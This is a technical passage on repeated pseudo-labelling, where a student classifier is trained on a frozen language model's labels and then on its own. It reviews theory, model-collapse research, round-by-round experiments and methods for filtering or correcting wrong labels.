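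The stochastic error falls because the noise in the first model points in all directions, while the new inputs span only half of them, a different half each time. Each round therefore removes about half of the noise's contribution to the risk, which Wu and colleagues call denoising. The true pattern lies in the direction in which inputs vary most, and almost any sample covers most of that direction, so each round keeps 25/26 of the pattern, or about 96%. They call the loss of the rest signal forgetting. This loss is small at first but accumulates, and once most of the noise is gone, further rounds bring little benefit to offset it.

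The best stopping point exists only because noise and signal fade at different speeds. With s = 1 they fade equally fast, and the recursions simplify to

Rₜ = r² × [1 − 1/(1 + τ)ᵗ⁺¹] + σ² / [τ(1 + τ)ᵗ].

The risk now either falls in every round or rises in every round. It falls only if σ²/τ is greater than r²/(1 + τ), which is also the condition for the first model to be worse than always predicting zero. The apparent improvement is then just the model fading towards zero. (The appendix to the paper gives a different threshold, which doesn't follow from its own recursions.)

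The same fall and rise can occur outside linear models. When Wu and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on photographs with 40% of the labels corrupted, its error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%.

They propose a formula for choosing when to stop that needs no clean labels. It measures how far each round's predictions are from the original noisy labels and corrects for the fact that the first model was fitted to those labels. In their setting, the result approaches the true risk plus σ². Since σ² is the same in every round, the round with the lowest value is still the best. The shop would be safer using its 600 gold messages, since checking against the teacher's labels can't detect errors that the student copied from them.

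### Consistent errors behave like signal

In this model, random noise enters once, in the first set of labels, but a language model's errors often recur on similar texts. Wu and colleagues don't analyse recurring errors, but the effect of such errors follows from their version of the model with several strong directions. Each fit keeps a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + τ) of the strength of any pattern in a direction with variance sⱼ, whether or not the pattern is correct.

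Suppose the teacher's labels also contain a consistent error with a coefficient of 0.2, in a second direction with variance 25. In the example above, this error adds about 0.92 to the first model's systematic error and still adds 0.79 to the third's, so most of it remains. The procedure removes most of the stochastic error, which falls from 1.04 to 0.31 over the same rounds.

An error in a weak direction fades, but a correct pattern in an equally weak direction fades just as fast. With a variance of 1, only one eighth of either coefficient remains after three fits. If the shop's messages about product faults are rare and have little in common, repeated rounds could erase a correct rule for recognising them while the more regular gift-card error survives. It is uncertain how closely this applies to a pre-trained student such as RoBERTa, which has already learned a good deal about language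 before training on the labels.

### Keeping the frozen teacher in the loop

So far, the original teacher has labelled data only at the start, but the shop could have it label part of the data in every round. A simple calculation with illustrative rates gives an idea of the effect.

Let eₜ be the share of wrong labels in the training data of round t. Suppose that each student corrects a share c of the wrong labels and spoils a share m of the right ones when it labels the next batch. A share λ of that batch gets its labels from the frozen teacher, whose error rate is a, and the student labels the rest. Then

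eₜ₊₁ = λa + (1 − λ) × [(1 − c)eₜ + m(1 − eₜ)].

Without the teacher, λ is zero and the error rate approaches m/(c + m), whatever its starting value. The table compares a poor student with a good one, both starting with labels from a teacher that is wrong 15% of the time.

| Round | Poor student alone | Poor student, half teacher labels | Good student alone | Good student, half teacher labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
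| Start | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 17.8% | 16.4% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 17.0% | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Limit | 33.3% | 17.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% |

The poor student corrects 10% of wrong labels and spoils 5% of right ones. Because 85% of the labels are right at the start, it spoils far more than it corrects. It would break even if it spoiled only about 1.8% of the right ones. The good student, with c = 0.30 and m = 0.03, corrects more labels than it spoils until the error rate falls to 9.1%.

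Having the teacher supply half of the labels roughly halves the poor student's final error rate, but it also costs the good student most of its improvement. This is because the limit is a weighted average of the teacher's error rate, a, and the rate that the students would reach alone, m/(c + m). The weights are in the ratio

λ : (1 − λ)(c + m).

For the poor student, this gives the teacher 87% of the weight. If the teacher labelled only a tenth of each batch, its weight would still be 43%, and the error rate would settle at 25.5% instead of 33.3%.

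Gold labels would be a better anchor, since they pull the error rate towards zero, but the shop has too few of them. If it mixed its 600 gold messages into 200,000 student-labelled ones and counted each message equally, about 32.7% of the poor student's labels would still end up wrong. The gold messages would need much more weight in training to lower the error rate noticeably.

In practice, c and m would change from round to round. The easiest errors to correct disappear first, so c probably falls. It is also close to zero for errors that the student has learned as a rule, such as the gift-card error. Continuing to use the teacher's labels can stop the students from drifting away from them, but it can't correct errors that the teacher and students share.

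Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for a frozen checker, which is close to design (d). In each round, a linear model generates labels, a fixed verifier accepts only those close enough to its own estimate, and the model trains on the accepted examples. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, which they call its "knowledge center". A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

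The outcome therefore depends on how biased the verifier is. With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first, because rejecting implausible labels reduces random error, then levels off or gets worse as it approaches the verifier's estimate. With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it began. In a simulation of 60 rounds, a model with a biased verifier settled on the verifier's estimate instead of the true value. A shop might therefore see several rounds of real improvement before the verifier's errors prevent further gains.

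A fixed mixture of teacher and student labels is crude. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the best way to combine them when there are two classes and the original errors are random. For each example, they calculate the probability q that the true class is +1, given the original label and the model's current prediction, and train on the target 2q − 1. A confident prediction can then override the original label, while an uncertain one mostly leaves it in place.

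They tested a practical version on photographs of two noodle soups, pho and ramen, with 45% of the labels flipped. The initial model scored 58.1%. Ten rounds of training on its own hard labels alone raised the score to 62.6%, and the combined labels raised it to 76.6%, although the three runs varied widely. On medical images of pneumonia, the gap was smaller, with the model's own labels giving 68.1% and the combination 71.4%.

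Even this method doesn't always help. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, retraining improves an initial model that is poor enough but can make a good one worse. The method also needs an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If the student has copied an error from the teacher, the formula treats their agreement as evidence for the wrong label.

### What carries over from model collapse

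The danger of training on a model's own output is best known from research on model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in a generative model's performance as developers train each generation on more and more AI-generated data. In model collapse, the models produce the texts or images, whereas in pseudo-labelling the customers still write the messages and a model produces only the labels.

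In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), two language models trained on their own text for ten generations. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 within three generations, then fell to 0.31. Keeping the passages that scored best on comprehension tasks prevented the decline, but keeping a random selection did not.

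Each round uses real messages from the shop's archive, so rare messages can't disappear in this way, but rare labels can. Suppose that 5% of messages are about product faults, and that each student finds only 80% of the messages labelled as faults in its training data and labels no other messages as faults. The label's share falls to 4% after one round and about 2.6% after three, although customers complain about faults as often as before.

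Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, study a form of collapse that is much closer to pseudo-labelling. The inputs in each round are new and real, and only the labels come from the previous model. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they add fresh random noise to the labels every time. The test error then has three parts:

test error = error with clean labels + extra bias + (number of rounds × a constant).

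The last part grows with every round, whereas the stochastic error in Wu and colleagues' model fades. Which result is more relevant depends on how the student assigns labels. Always choosing the most probable class adds no new noise, but drawing labels at random from the student's probabilities would add some in each round.

The extra bias corresponds to signal forgetting and disappears if each round has at least as many examples as features. Dohmatob and colleagues found that with fewer examples and no label noise, the bias grows each round if the inputs are new, but stays the same after the first round if the inputs are reused. Reusing inputs projects the model onto the same directions again, which changes nothing. Relabelling the same part of the archive would therefore limit forgetting in the linear model, but it would also end the denoising.

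*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares three ways of training a series of linear models on generated labels. When each model trained only on labels from the one before, the squared error grew in proportion to the number of rounds. If the batch of new labels also grew each round, the error grew only logarithmically. When each model trained on all the data so far, the error stayed below a fixed limit. This favours keeping the teacher's original labels in the training set instead of replacing them. However, the limit applies to random errors that build up over the rounds, and the shop's original labels already contain the teacher's systematic errors.

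Keeping old data can fail if the pipeline first uses the labels to choose the student's input features. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, show that pseudo-labels can change the ranking of features from round to round until relevant ones drop out. They tested this on a dataset with 71 samples and measurements of 4,088 genes. Features chosen with pseudo-labels gave worse predictions even when the final model was trained on real labels, because the model could not learn from features that had already been removed.

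Replacing a fixed share of the pseudo-labels with real ones reduces the problem. Keeping all earlier data can avoid it, but only if the combined labels still rank the relevant features above the irrelevant ones. Otherwise, more data makes the wrong ranking more certain. BERT and RoBERTa don't have this weakness because they read the whole message. But a simpler classifier that used only the thousand most predictive words could drop "cracked" in one round and miss product faults in all the later ones.

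## What has been measured over repeated cycles?

In most experiments that report results round by round, the gains come in the first one or two rounds, and scores then level off or fall. This broadly matches the curve that linear models predict. Few of the experiments resemble the shop's plan, though, because the model being trained usually labels its own data and usually starts from human labels instead of a language model's.

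### When a model labels its own training data

In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media*, Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues (2026) sorted 1.68 million tweets by US senators into those about a policy problem, those about a solution, and all others. They trained BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets, on 3,467 human-labelled examples. The model then labelled the remaining tweets, and they added its most confident labels to the training set and retrained it. They repeated this several times, accepting less confident labels each time.

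The best version came in the second round, with a minimum confidence of 0.94 and only 192 pseudo-labels in the training set. It was right on 81.6% of 499 test tweets, and later versions did slightly worse. BERTweet trained on human labels alone scored about 79% against one expert's labels and 80.5% against another's. The standard error is about 1.7 points, so both the gain over human labels alone and the later decline could be chance.

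Melnyk and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to label the test tweets directly, and 65.8% of its labels were correct. With this prompt, a frozen GPT-4 would have been a much worse teacher than the self-trained student. Some of GPT-4's errors may come from the prompt, which gave only one-line definitions of the groups. It described the third group as political tweets that don't focus on problems or solutions, but the experts had used that group mostly for birthday wishes, greetings and mentions of meetings with constituents.

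*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Sanders, Henter and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Its speech synthesiser takes labels that specify which words to stress or which of five emotions to express. To label a recording, the researchers freeze the current model, adjust the label until the model reproduces the recording as closely as it can, and take the nearest permitted label. They then resume training on the human-labelled and machine-labelled recordings together, and the updated model relabels everything, so the labeller changes between rounds.

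With human labels for 1% of the data and 50 passes through the data per round, F1 for stressed words fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. For emotions, 50 passes per round produced worse labels than the initial model's, whatever the number of human labels. Shorter rounds did better. With 10 passes per round and human labels for 5% of the data, F1 for emotions rose from about 0.35 to over 0.45, with almost all of the gain in the first round.

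The benefit also depended on the number of human labels. With only 50 labelled recordings, the emotion labels did not improve, probably because the first model was too poor to give useful labels. With human labels for 20% of the data, repeated rounds brought no benefit on either task.

Better labels did lead to better speech. Sanders and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the labels from the best round and compared it with a model trained on labels from a single pass. Listeners preferred the model trained on the best round's labels in three of four comparisons, with estimated preference rates of 63% to 68%, and had no preference in the fourth. However, Sanders and colleagues needed validation recordings with human labels to find the best round.

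Training a speech recogniser on its own transcripts can give worse results than using no unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues, who built the ReHear system described earlier, compared three ways of training a recogniser on four collections of recordings. The first used only human transcripts, the second added the recogniser's own transcripts, and the third added transcripts that an audio language model had corrected. The figures are word error rates in percent, so lower is better.

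| Recordings | Human transcripts only | With its own transcripts | With corrected transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-21 (company calls) | 6.76 | 8.02 | 6.34 |
| Earnings-22 (calls, varied accents) | 12.54 | 14.02 | 12.01 |
| SPGISpeech (company calls) | 2.41 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| AMI (meetings) | 9.66 | 16.52 | 9.45 |

Each run lasted three rounds, and Liu and colleagues kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. The recogniser that trained on its own transcripts therefore did poorly even in its best version. It did worst on the meetings, where people interrupt themselves and speak without a script.

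### How long to train in each round

A model that has memorised wrong labels will repeat them when it relabels the same data. This would explain why 50 passes per round did so much harm in Sanders and colleagues' experiment. However, after the same number of rounds, a model trained for 50 passes per round has had five times as much training as one trained for 10, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of longer rounds from that of more total training.

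In the later rounds, three passes per round sometimes gave better labels than ten, but ten was more reliable across tasks. Sanders and colleagues treat the number of passes as a setting to tune for each dataset.

Liu and colleagues compared two training schedules. The constant schedule keeps the same learning rate and number of passes in every round, while the shrinking schedule halves the learning rate and removes one pass each round. Both use the audio language model to correct transcripts. The results are word error rates on the Earnings-21 test set, where round 0 is the recogniser before any training on the task.

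| Round | Constant training | Shrinking training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.98 | 8.98 |
| 1 | 6.48 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 6.35 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
| 4 | 6.75 | 6.48 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 6.53 |

With constant training, the error rate was lowest in round 2 but had risen to 6.77% by round 5. That is about the same as with human transcripts alone, so the later rounds had cancelled the benefit of the unlabelled recordings. The shrinking schedule kept most of the gain.

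The two schedules should be identical in the first round, but their results differ by 0.18 points, so differences that small in this table mean little. The rise of 0.42 points under constant training is more than twice as large. The shrinking schedule may work only because a model that barely changes can't get much worse, in which case it preserves the early gains without correcting any errors.

Another precaution is to train a new model from scratch in each round, so that memorised errors don't remain in the weights. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this in *SemiSAM-O1* with a model that outlines the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, in MRI scans. They had one human-annotated scan and 74 unlabelled ones. To make the first pseudo-labels, they used SAM-Med3D, a large image model with frozen weights, to describe each small region of a scan numerically. They labelled a region as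 atrium if its description was closer to that of the atrium in the annotated scan than to that of the background.

A new model then trained on these labels and produced the next set. Accuracy was measured by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined size. On the unlabelled scans, the pseudo-labels' score rose from 47.3% to 73.5% after the first round and 76.7% after the second, then stayed between 76.4% and 76.7%.

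In the three test scans that Zhang and colleagues show, the errors stayed in the same places from the third round on. Restarting cleared the weights, but the pseudo-labels passed the errors to each new model. Zhang and colleagues call this confirmation bias and argue that the early rounds removed the obvious mistakes and left the systematic ones. Their pictures support the second claim but don't show whether the model also became more confident in its errors.

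Scores leveled off well below what the same type of model reaches with human labels. The best model scored 76.8% on test scans, compared with 88.2% for one trained on human annotations for all the scans.

### Labels from a different source of information

Some systems give the student information it could not have produced alone. In ReHear, that information comes from a language model that takes the recording as input. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (Peng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), it comes from the links between documents. Peng and colleagues paired the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with a graph neural network, which classifies a document partly by the documents linked to it. They had three human labels per category.

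In each round, the language model and the graph network label the same batch of documents and pass their most confident labels to each other. Each then trains on the labels it received and on the human labels. On the Cora citation network, the language model's labels were about 80% accurate at first and 87% later, while the graph network's labels were 97% to 100% accurate throughout. The language model's accuracy on test papers rose from 78.9% in round 1 to 85.9% in round 19.

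The exchange works because the two models tend to fail on different documents. In a larger citation network, before any exchange, the graph network was wrong on about 85% of papers with a single link and 65% of well-connected ones. The language model was wrong on about half of the papers, regardless of how many links they had. After the exchange, the graph network made far fewer errors on papers with few links.

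Every second round, if the language model has changed its answer and now agrees with the graph network, Peng and colleagues also train it to prefer the new answer to the old one. This treats agreement as a sign of correctness, so it could also reinforce an error that both models now share. On average, this extra training helped. Without it, the best score fell from 91.3% to 89.4% on the PubMed citation network and from 82.8% to 79.7% on a network of Amazon products.

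These last figures are the highest test accuracies reached in any round. Choosing the round by its test accuracy makes the scores slightly too high and would hide a later decline. The shop couldn't copy the method directly because its messages have no citations, but a record of what each customer ordered might serve a similar purpose.

A model can also supply better labels by breaking a task into parts. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, to write Bash pipelines, which are chains of text-processing commands. They first trained it on 119 single commands with correct answers. In later rounds, it labelled longer tasks for itself, either by writing the whole pipeline at once (a direct label) or by writing parts that a program then joined (a composed label).

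| Round | Commands in each pipeline | Composed labels correct | Direct labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90.6% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 80.6% | 0.5% |

The direct labels were poor from the start because the initial model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command. Training on these labels could do little to teach it to write pipelines. After three rounds, the model trained on direct labels got at most 11% of test pipelines right at each length from two to six commands, while the model trained on composed labels got 83% to 94% right.

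The ten-point fall in the accuracy of composed labels is harder to interpret, since the pipelines also grew longer each round. Meanwhile, the student's accuracy rose between rounds 1 and 3, by 10.3 points on five-command test pipelines and by 21.4 points on six-command ones. A falling share of correct labels therefore doesn't always mean the student is getting worse, especially if the tasks are getting harder.

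Composed labels for multi-step reasoning questions became more accurate even though the questions became longer. With a nine-billion-parameter model, 65.2% of labels were correct for two-step questions in round 1, and 70.5% were correct for four-step questions in round 3. But some correct labels had at least one intermediate answer that differed from the reference, and these grew from 8.9% of all labels in round 1 to 36.8% in round 3. Some of those intermediate answers may have differed only in wording, while others were probably wrong but didn't affect the final answer.

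Shin and colleagues' experiments with addition show the effect of a systematic error. To label a long sum, their program splits both numbers into blocks, has the model add each pair of blocks, and joins the results. This gives a wrong answer whenever a digit must carry from one block to the next. When such sums were kept, the share of correct labels fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the eighth, because later rounds used longer numbers, which have more blocks and therefore more carries. Nearly all the wrong labels came from the way the program joined the blocks, so a model that added every block perfectly would have produced almost as many. When such sums were excluded, over 96% of the labels were correct in every round.

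### What changes if the teacher is frozen?

There is very little round-by-round evidence for the shop's case, where the teacher is a frozen language model. Of the experiments in this section, only *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) trains a student on a frozen language model's labels, and the language model supplies them only once. The experiment uses design (c): GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini sorts the texts into a positive and a negative pile, then a classifier trains on the two piles and re-sorts all the texts, repeating these two steps for five rounds.

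The training method allows for wrong labels in both piles. Write L(P, −) for the average loss on the positive pile if every text in it counted as negative, and so on for the other combinations. The classifier then minimises

loss = a × L(P, +) − b × L(P, −) − c × L(N, +) + d × L(N, −).

The weights depend on the share of truly positive texts in each pile and overall. If half of all texts are truly positive, along with 80% of the positive pile and 20% of the negative pile, then a and d are 0.67, and b and c are 0.17. The subtracted terms cancel the average effect of the wrong labels. Another adjustment stops the classifier from driving parts of the loss below zero, which would cause overfitting. Asano and colleagues estimated the shares from 50 labelled examples.

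Asano and colleagues tested this on tweets about COVID-19, patents for green plastics and the structures of molecules. Over five rounds, accuracy rose above that of the language model's own labels on all three tasks. They also had GPT-4o repeatedly review and revise its own answers, but this did not give comparable gains. This suggests that a frozen model gains little from checking its own work, which is relevant to design (d).

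The formula doesn't fully explain the improvement, however. The cancellation is exact only under class-conditional noise, and the gift-card messages would already break that assumption in the first round. The assumption is even less realistic in later rounds, because the classifier has sorted every text by its content. The formula also doesn't correct errors that the classifier has learned as a rule.

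The table compares this experiment with those in which the labeller changes. The second column gives the source of the labels after the first round.

| Experiment | Who labels | Is the labeller frozen? | What carries over between rounds | Course of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melnyk and colleagues | Student | No | Human labels and accepted pseudo-labels | Best in round 2 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Student | No | Human labels and weights | Fell with long rounds, steadier with short ones |
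| Liu and colleagues | Student, then an audio language model | No, both are retrained | Human transcripts and weights | Best in round 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Student, with corrections | Only the image model behind the corrections | One human-labelled scan and pseudo-labels | Level after round 2 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two models, for each other | No | Human labels and weights | Rose until round 19 on Cora |
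| Shin and colleagues | Student, in parts | No | Human-labelled parts and weights | Bash labels fell, test accuracy rose |
| Asano and colleagues | Student | The language model is, but it labels only once | Pseudo-labels | Rose over five rounds |

The tasks and methods differ too much between rows for a comparison to show what freezing does. A fair test would change only whether the model is frozen. Peng and colleagues came close when they froze the graph network after its initial training but kept training the language model. The language model's best accuracy fell from 91.3% to 76.7% on PubMed and from 82.8% to 79.8% on the Amazon products.

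The large loss on PubMed probably has more to do with the quality of the frozen teacher than with freezing itself. The graph network learned from only nine human labels, and a standard graph network scores about 68% with that few. Peng and colleagues didn't try freezing the language model, which would be closer to the shop's case.

Shin and colleagues' results suggest that it may be worth continuing to label with a good initial model during self-training. Their initial model wrote each command of a test pipeline separately, and a program joined the commands. Without any further training, it was right on 94.9% of pipelines on average and on 92.9% of those with six commands. During self-training, the updated model instead wrote all but the last command of each longer pipeline in one go, and 19.4% of its labels were wrong by round 3. The later labels would probably have been better if the initial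 model had continued to label one command at a time. However, the test pipelines seem to have been somewhat easier than the training ones, since the initial model was right on only 90.6% of the labels in round 1.

The reasoning questions gave a different result. On four-step questions, the initial nine-billion-parameter model was right 43.9% of the time when it answered step by step, while the trained model was right 51.5% of the time without help dividing up the question. On two-step questions, the initial model did better, with 63.4% right against the trained model's 59.2%. A frozen labeller did well here when it had few unreliable steps to combine, and updating the model helped when errors accumulated over several steps.

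Freezing a teacher's weights also doesn't keep its labels constant if the student's output is part of the teacher's input. In SemiSAM+, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, the frozen image model outlines the atrium at every training step, using the student's current guess to locate it, so a poor guess leads to a poor outline. With one annotated scan, SemiSAM+ raised the student's test score only from 40.6% to 48.9%. The newer method, which doesn't give the frozen model the student's guess, reached 72.0% after one round. The shop would face the same problem in design (d) if it showed the teacher the student's proposed label and the teacher tended to accept it.

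Keeping the frozen model in the training loop was also slow. In one version of SemiSAM+, it took up 8.8 of the 15.7 hours of training. Three full rounds of the newer method took 10.4 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also use the frozen model between rounds. They take the tenth of scans on which the student is least certain and use the frozen model to find the five most similar scans, for each one, among those the student is more certain about. A vote among those five replaces the uncertain scan's label. Without this step, the test score stayed at 45% to 46% in every round, and they conclude that the step is essential. But they describe it as first happening after the first model has been trained, so leaving it out should not have changed that model's score of 72.0%. The version without the step probably also differed in some other way, and the experiment doesn't show how much the correction contributes.

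A teacher can also be updated slowly, rather than frozen or fully updated, by making its weights a running average of the student's. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure with four training methods, two of which are based on such an average. After three rounds, those two scored 75.7% and 75.6%, and the others scored 73.4% and 73.8%. The methods differ in other ways, and the test set has only 20 scans, so a two-point gap is weak evidence that averaging helps.

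### What the declining runs have in common

All the runs that declined used labels from a model that had already trained on earlier pseudo-labels. Sanders and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Melnyk and colleagues all kept their human labels in the training data in every round and still saw declines. Mixing gold messages into the shop's training data might slow a decline, but these results are no reason to rely on it.

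The clearest declines were in the two speech experiments, where the models also kept their weights between rounds and went on training at full strength. Zhang and colleagues restarted their models each round, and the scores levelled off. This difference is consistent with memorised errors building up in the weights, but none of these experiments compares restarting with continuing on the same task.

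In ReHear, a second source of information delayed the decline but did not prevent it. One possible reason is that the corrector learns from the recogniser's mistakes on the human-labelled recordings. After the first round, the recogniser has also trained on those recordings, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on them than on new speech. The corrector would then train on fewer of the errors it has to repair in new speech. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but training the corrector on human-labelled recordings that the recogniser has never trained on would avoid the problem.

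Poor labels at the start make every later round harder. Shin and colleagues varied the initial accuracy of a small model that finds routes through a chain of rooms, then gave each version the same 12 rounds of training. The version that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on chains of two to 13 rooms, while the one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. A route fails if any room is wrong, so errors accumulate faster in this task than they would in sorting messages.

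The shop could use its gold messages to decide when to stop, as most of these researchers did with their own labelled data. With 600 messages, it would easily detect a collapse like the one in speech synthesis, but it might miss a loss of one point. If one of two successive students was right and the other wrong on 5% of the messages, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.9 points. Stopping after the second round would therefore be a sensible default unless the gold messages show a clear gain.

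## Can wrong labels be filtered out or corrected before training?

Filtering can remove many of a teacher's scattered errors, but it usually misses errors the teacher makes consistently. Before training a student, the shop can score every label, then drop the low-scoring ones, give them less weight or ask staff to replace them. Most available scores measure whether the teacher gives the same answer to a different prompt, whether a student predicts the same label, or whether similar messages have the same label. The gift-card error is consistent in all of these ways, so filtering would probably miss it.

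### The teacher's confidence

The easiest score to obtain is the teacher's confidence in its label. The shop can read it from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the possible answers, prompt the teacher to state it, or sample several answers and count how often they agree. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that probabilities have a theoretical advantage over stated confidence because they don't depend on how well the model reports its uncertainty.

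A filter based on probabilities can use either the largest one or the entropy of all of them,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With two labels, both measures rank messages in the same order. With four, they can differ. If two labels have 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, but if one has 0.5 and the other three share the rest equally, it is 1.24. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) compares the two measures as filters for machine-labelled reasoning. Making the filter on raw probability stricter barely changed the share of correct labels among those kept, while entropy gave a more reliable signal.

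Stated confidence is the fallback for models that return only text, and its quality varies widely. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy for 19 language models. The gap was about 0.07 for three recent Claude models and above 0.157 for the other 16. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no confidence estimate for 55% of items.

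A small gap between stated confidence and accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful filter. A teacher that stated 88% confidence on every message and was right on 88% of them would have no gap, but its confidence couldn't separate right labels from wrong ones. Stated confidence did separate them in *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), where seven models labelled 1,097 records of laboratory tests. Their high-confidence labels disagreed with the reference labels at most 5% of the time. Medium-confidence labels disagreed 33% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% of the time with GPT-OSS 20B, the only two models that used that level.

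A model can also be confident when it is wrong. In a small check of biographies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found an average confidence of 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. Some of the apparent overconfidence in the study came from bad reference answers and overly strict matching. Correcting these raised the measured accuracy of two models by three and four points. The shop should therefore check its gold label before concluding that a confident teacher is wrong.

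A teacher's confidence is most useful for finding wrong labels on messages that are ambiguous under its own reading of the categories. If the teacher reads billing as including gift cards, it won't find a gift card message ambiguous and can be confident in the wrong label. Kim and colleagues found that models share errors, which limits how much extra teachers can help. When teachers are combined, the most overconfident model can also dominate the result. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites earlier work that reduced calibration error by 46% by rescaling each model's confidence separately before combining them.

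### What a strict threshold costs

A higher threshold usually gives cleaner labels but fewer of them, and it removes more from some categories than from others. Suppose 5% of the shop's messages are about product faults, and the threshold keeps 90% of the labels in other categories but only 30% of those for faults. Faults then make up 1.7% of the training data. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for recognising what speakers want, abandons a single high threshold because rare classes seldom pass it.

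Developers often compensate for a rare class by oversampling it, either repeating its examples or generating similar artificial ones. *SemiScope* (2026) warns that this can multiply wrong labels. If a delivery complaint mislabeled "product fault" gets through the filter, oversampling creates more examples like it. The SemiScope system, which classifies security data, tunes the threshold between 0.5 and 0.99.

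Another option is a separate threshold for each class. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) tests this on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. One adjustment lowers the threshold for classes the model has learned poorly, and another compares how often the model predicts each class with its frequency in the labelled data. The model correctly labelled 77.1% of the pixels in rare classes with the first adjustment, 76.3% with the second and 86.4% with both. The share of its rare-class predictions that were correct also rose, to 84.0%.

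Sometimes a student does best when no labels are filtered out. *StreamHear* (2026) trained a speech recogniser on the most confident 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a teacher's transcripts. Its word error rate on company earnings calls fell steadily from 6.92% with the top quarter to 6.63% with all of them, and the pattern was the same on a second set of calls. The teacher had already adapted to this type of recording, so even its least confident transcripts were useful. A transcript with one wrong word also still contains many right ones, whereas a customer message has a single label that is either right or wrong. The shop therefore has more reason to filter, but its comparison should include a student trained on all the labels.

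### Replacing suspect labels with gold ones

Dropping a suspect label loses the example, while having a person relabel it keeps the example but takes staff time. Lu and Smith tested relabeling with their 7B teacher and RoBERTa student, and chose which labels to replace in two ways. The first ranked texts by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities and replaced the labels of the most uncertain 5% or 25%. The second gave the teacher several prompts with different solved examples and replaced a label whenever the teacher's answer changed. The table shows the student's average accuracy over five runs.

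| Dataset | Teacher's labels only | Gold labels where entropy was high | Gold labels where prompts disagreed | Gold labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.95 | 93.28 | 93.46 | 93.84 |
| Ecommerce | 92.74 | 91.79 | 95.14 | 96.26 |
| Manifestos | 71.51 | 71.06 | 81.58 | 83.56 |
| Toxic | 83.89 | 81.56 | 89.17 | 91.13 |

Selection by entropy lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, although gold labels can only make the training labels more accurate. The drops on Manifestos and Toxic are well within the variation between runs, but the drop on Ecommerce is about twice its standard error. This suggests that entropy picked out few of the labels that mattered. Selection by entropy did somewhat better on rare classes, raising macro F1 from 56.5 to 61.4 on Toxic and from 60.6 to 62.5 on Manifestos.

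Selection by disagreement between prompts raised accuracy on all four datasets and closed between 57% and 84% of the gap between the teacher's labels and gold labels. It also made the student much more stable on Manifestos, where the share of texts with the same prediction in all five runs rose from 30% to 82%.

Lu and Smith write in their introduction that both methods recover 60–75% of the lost performance and that neither makes training more stable. Their table does not support either claim. Entropy recovered about 37% of the lost accuracy on IMDB and none on the other datasets, and disagreement between prompts clearly improved stability on three of the four datasets.

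The comparison may still make the second method look better than it is, because the two methods were not limited to the same number of gold labels. Entropy selection replaces a fixed share of the labels, but the second method replaces every label that changes between prompts. If the prompts disagreed on 40% of the manifesto sentences, for example, much of the gain would come from the larger number of gold labels. The shop would need to compare the methods using the same number of hours of staff time.

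Disagreement between prompts may reveal errors that entropy misses. The solved examples influence how the teacher interprets a category, so changing them can expose labels that depend on an unclear definition, even if the teacher is confident each time. An example about a gift card might expose the gift-card error, but five prompts that never mention gift cards would probably all produce "billing". The method also multiplies the cost of labelling by the number of prompts. If the shop labelled 5,000 messages with five prompts and the label changed for 10% of them, it would pay for 25,000 answers and staff would have to sort 500 messages.

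### Keeping the labels that a student predicts

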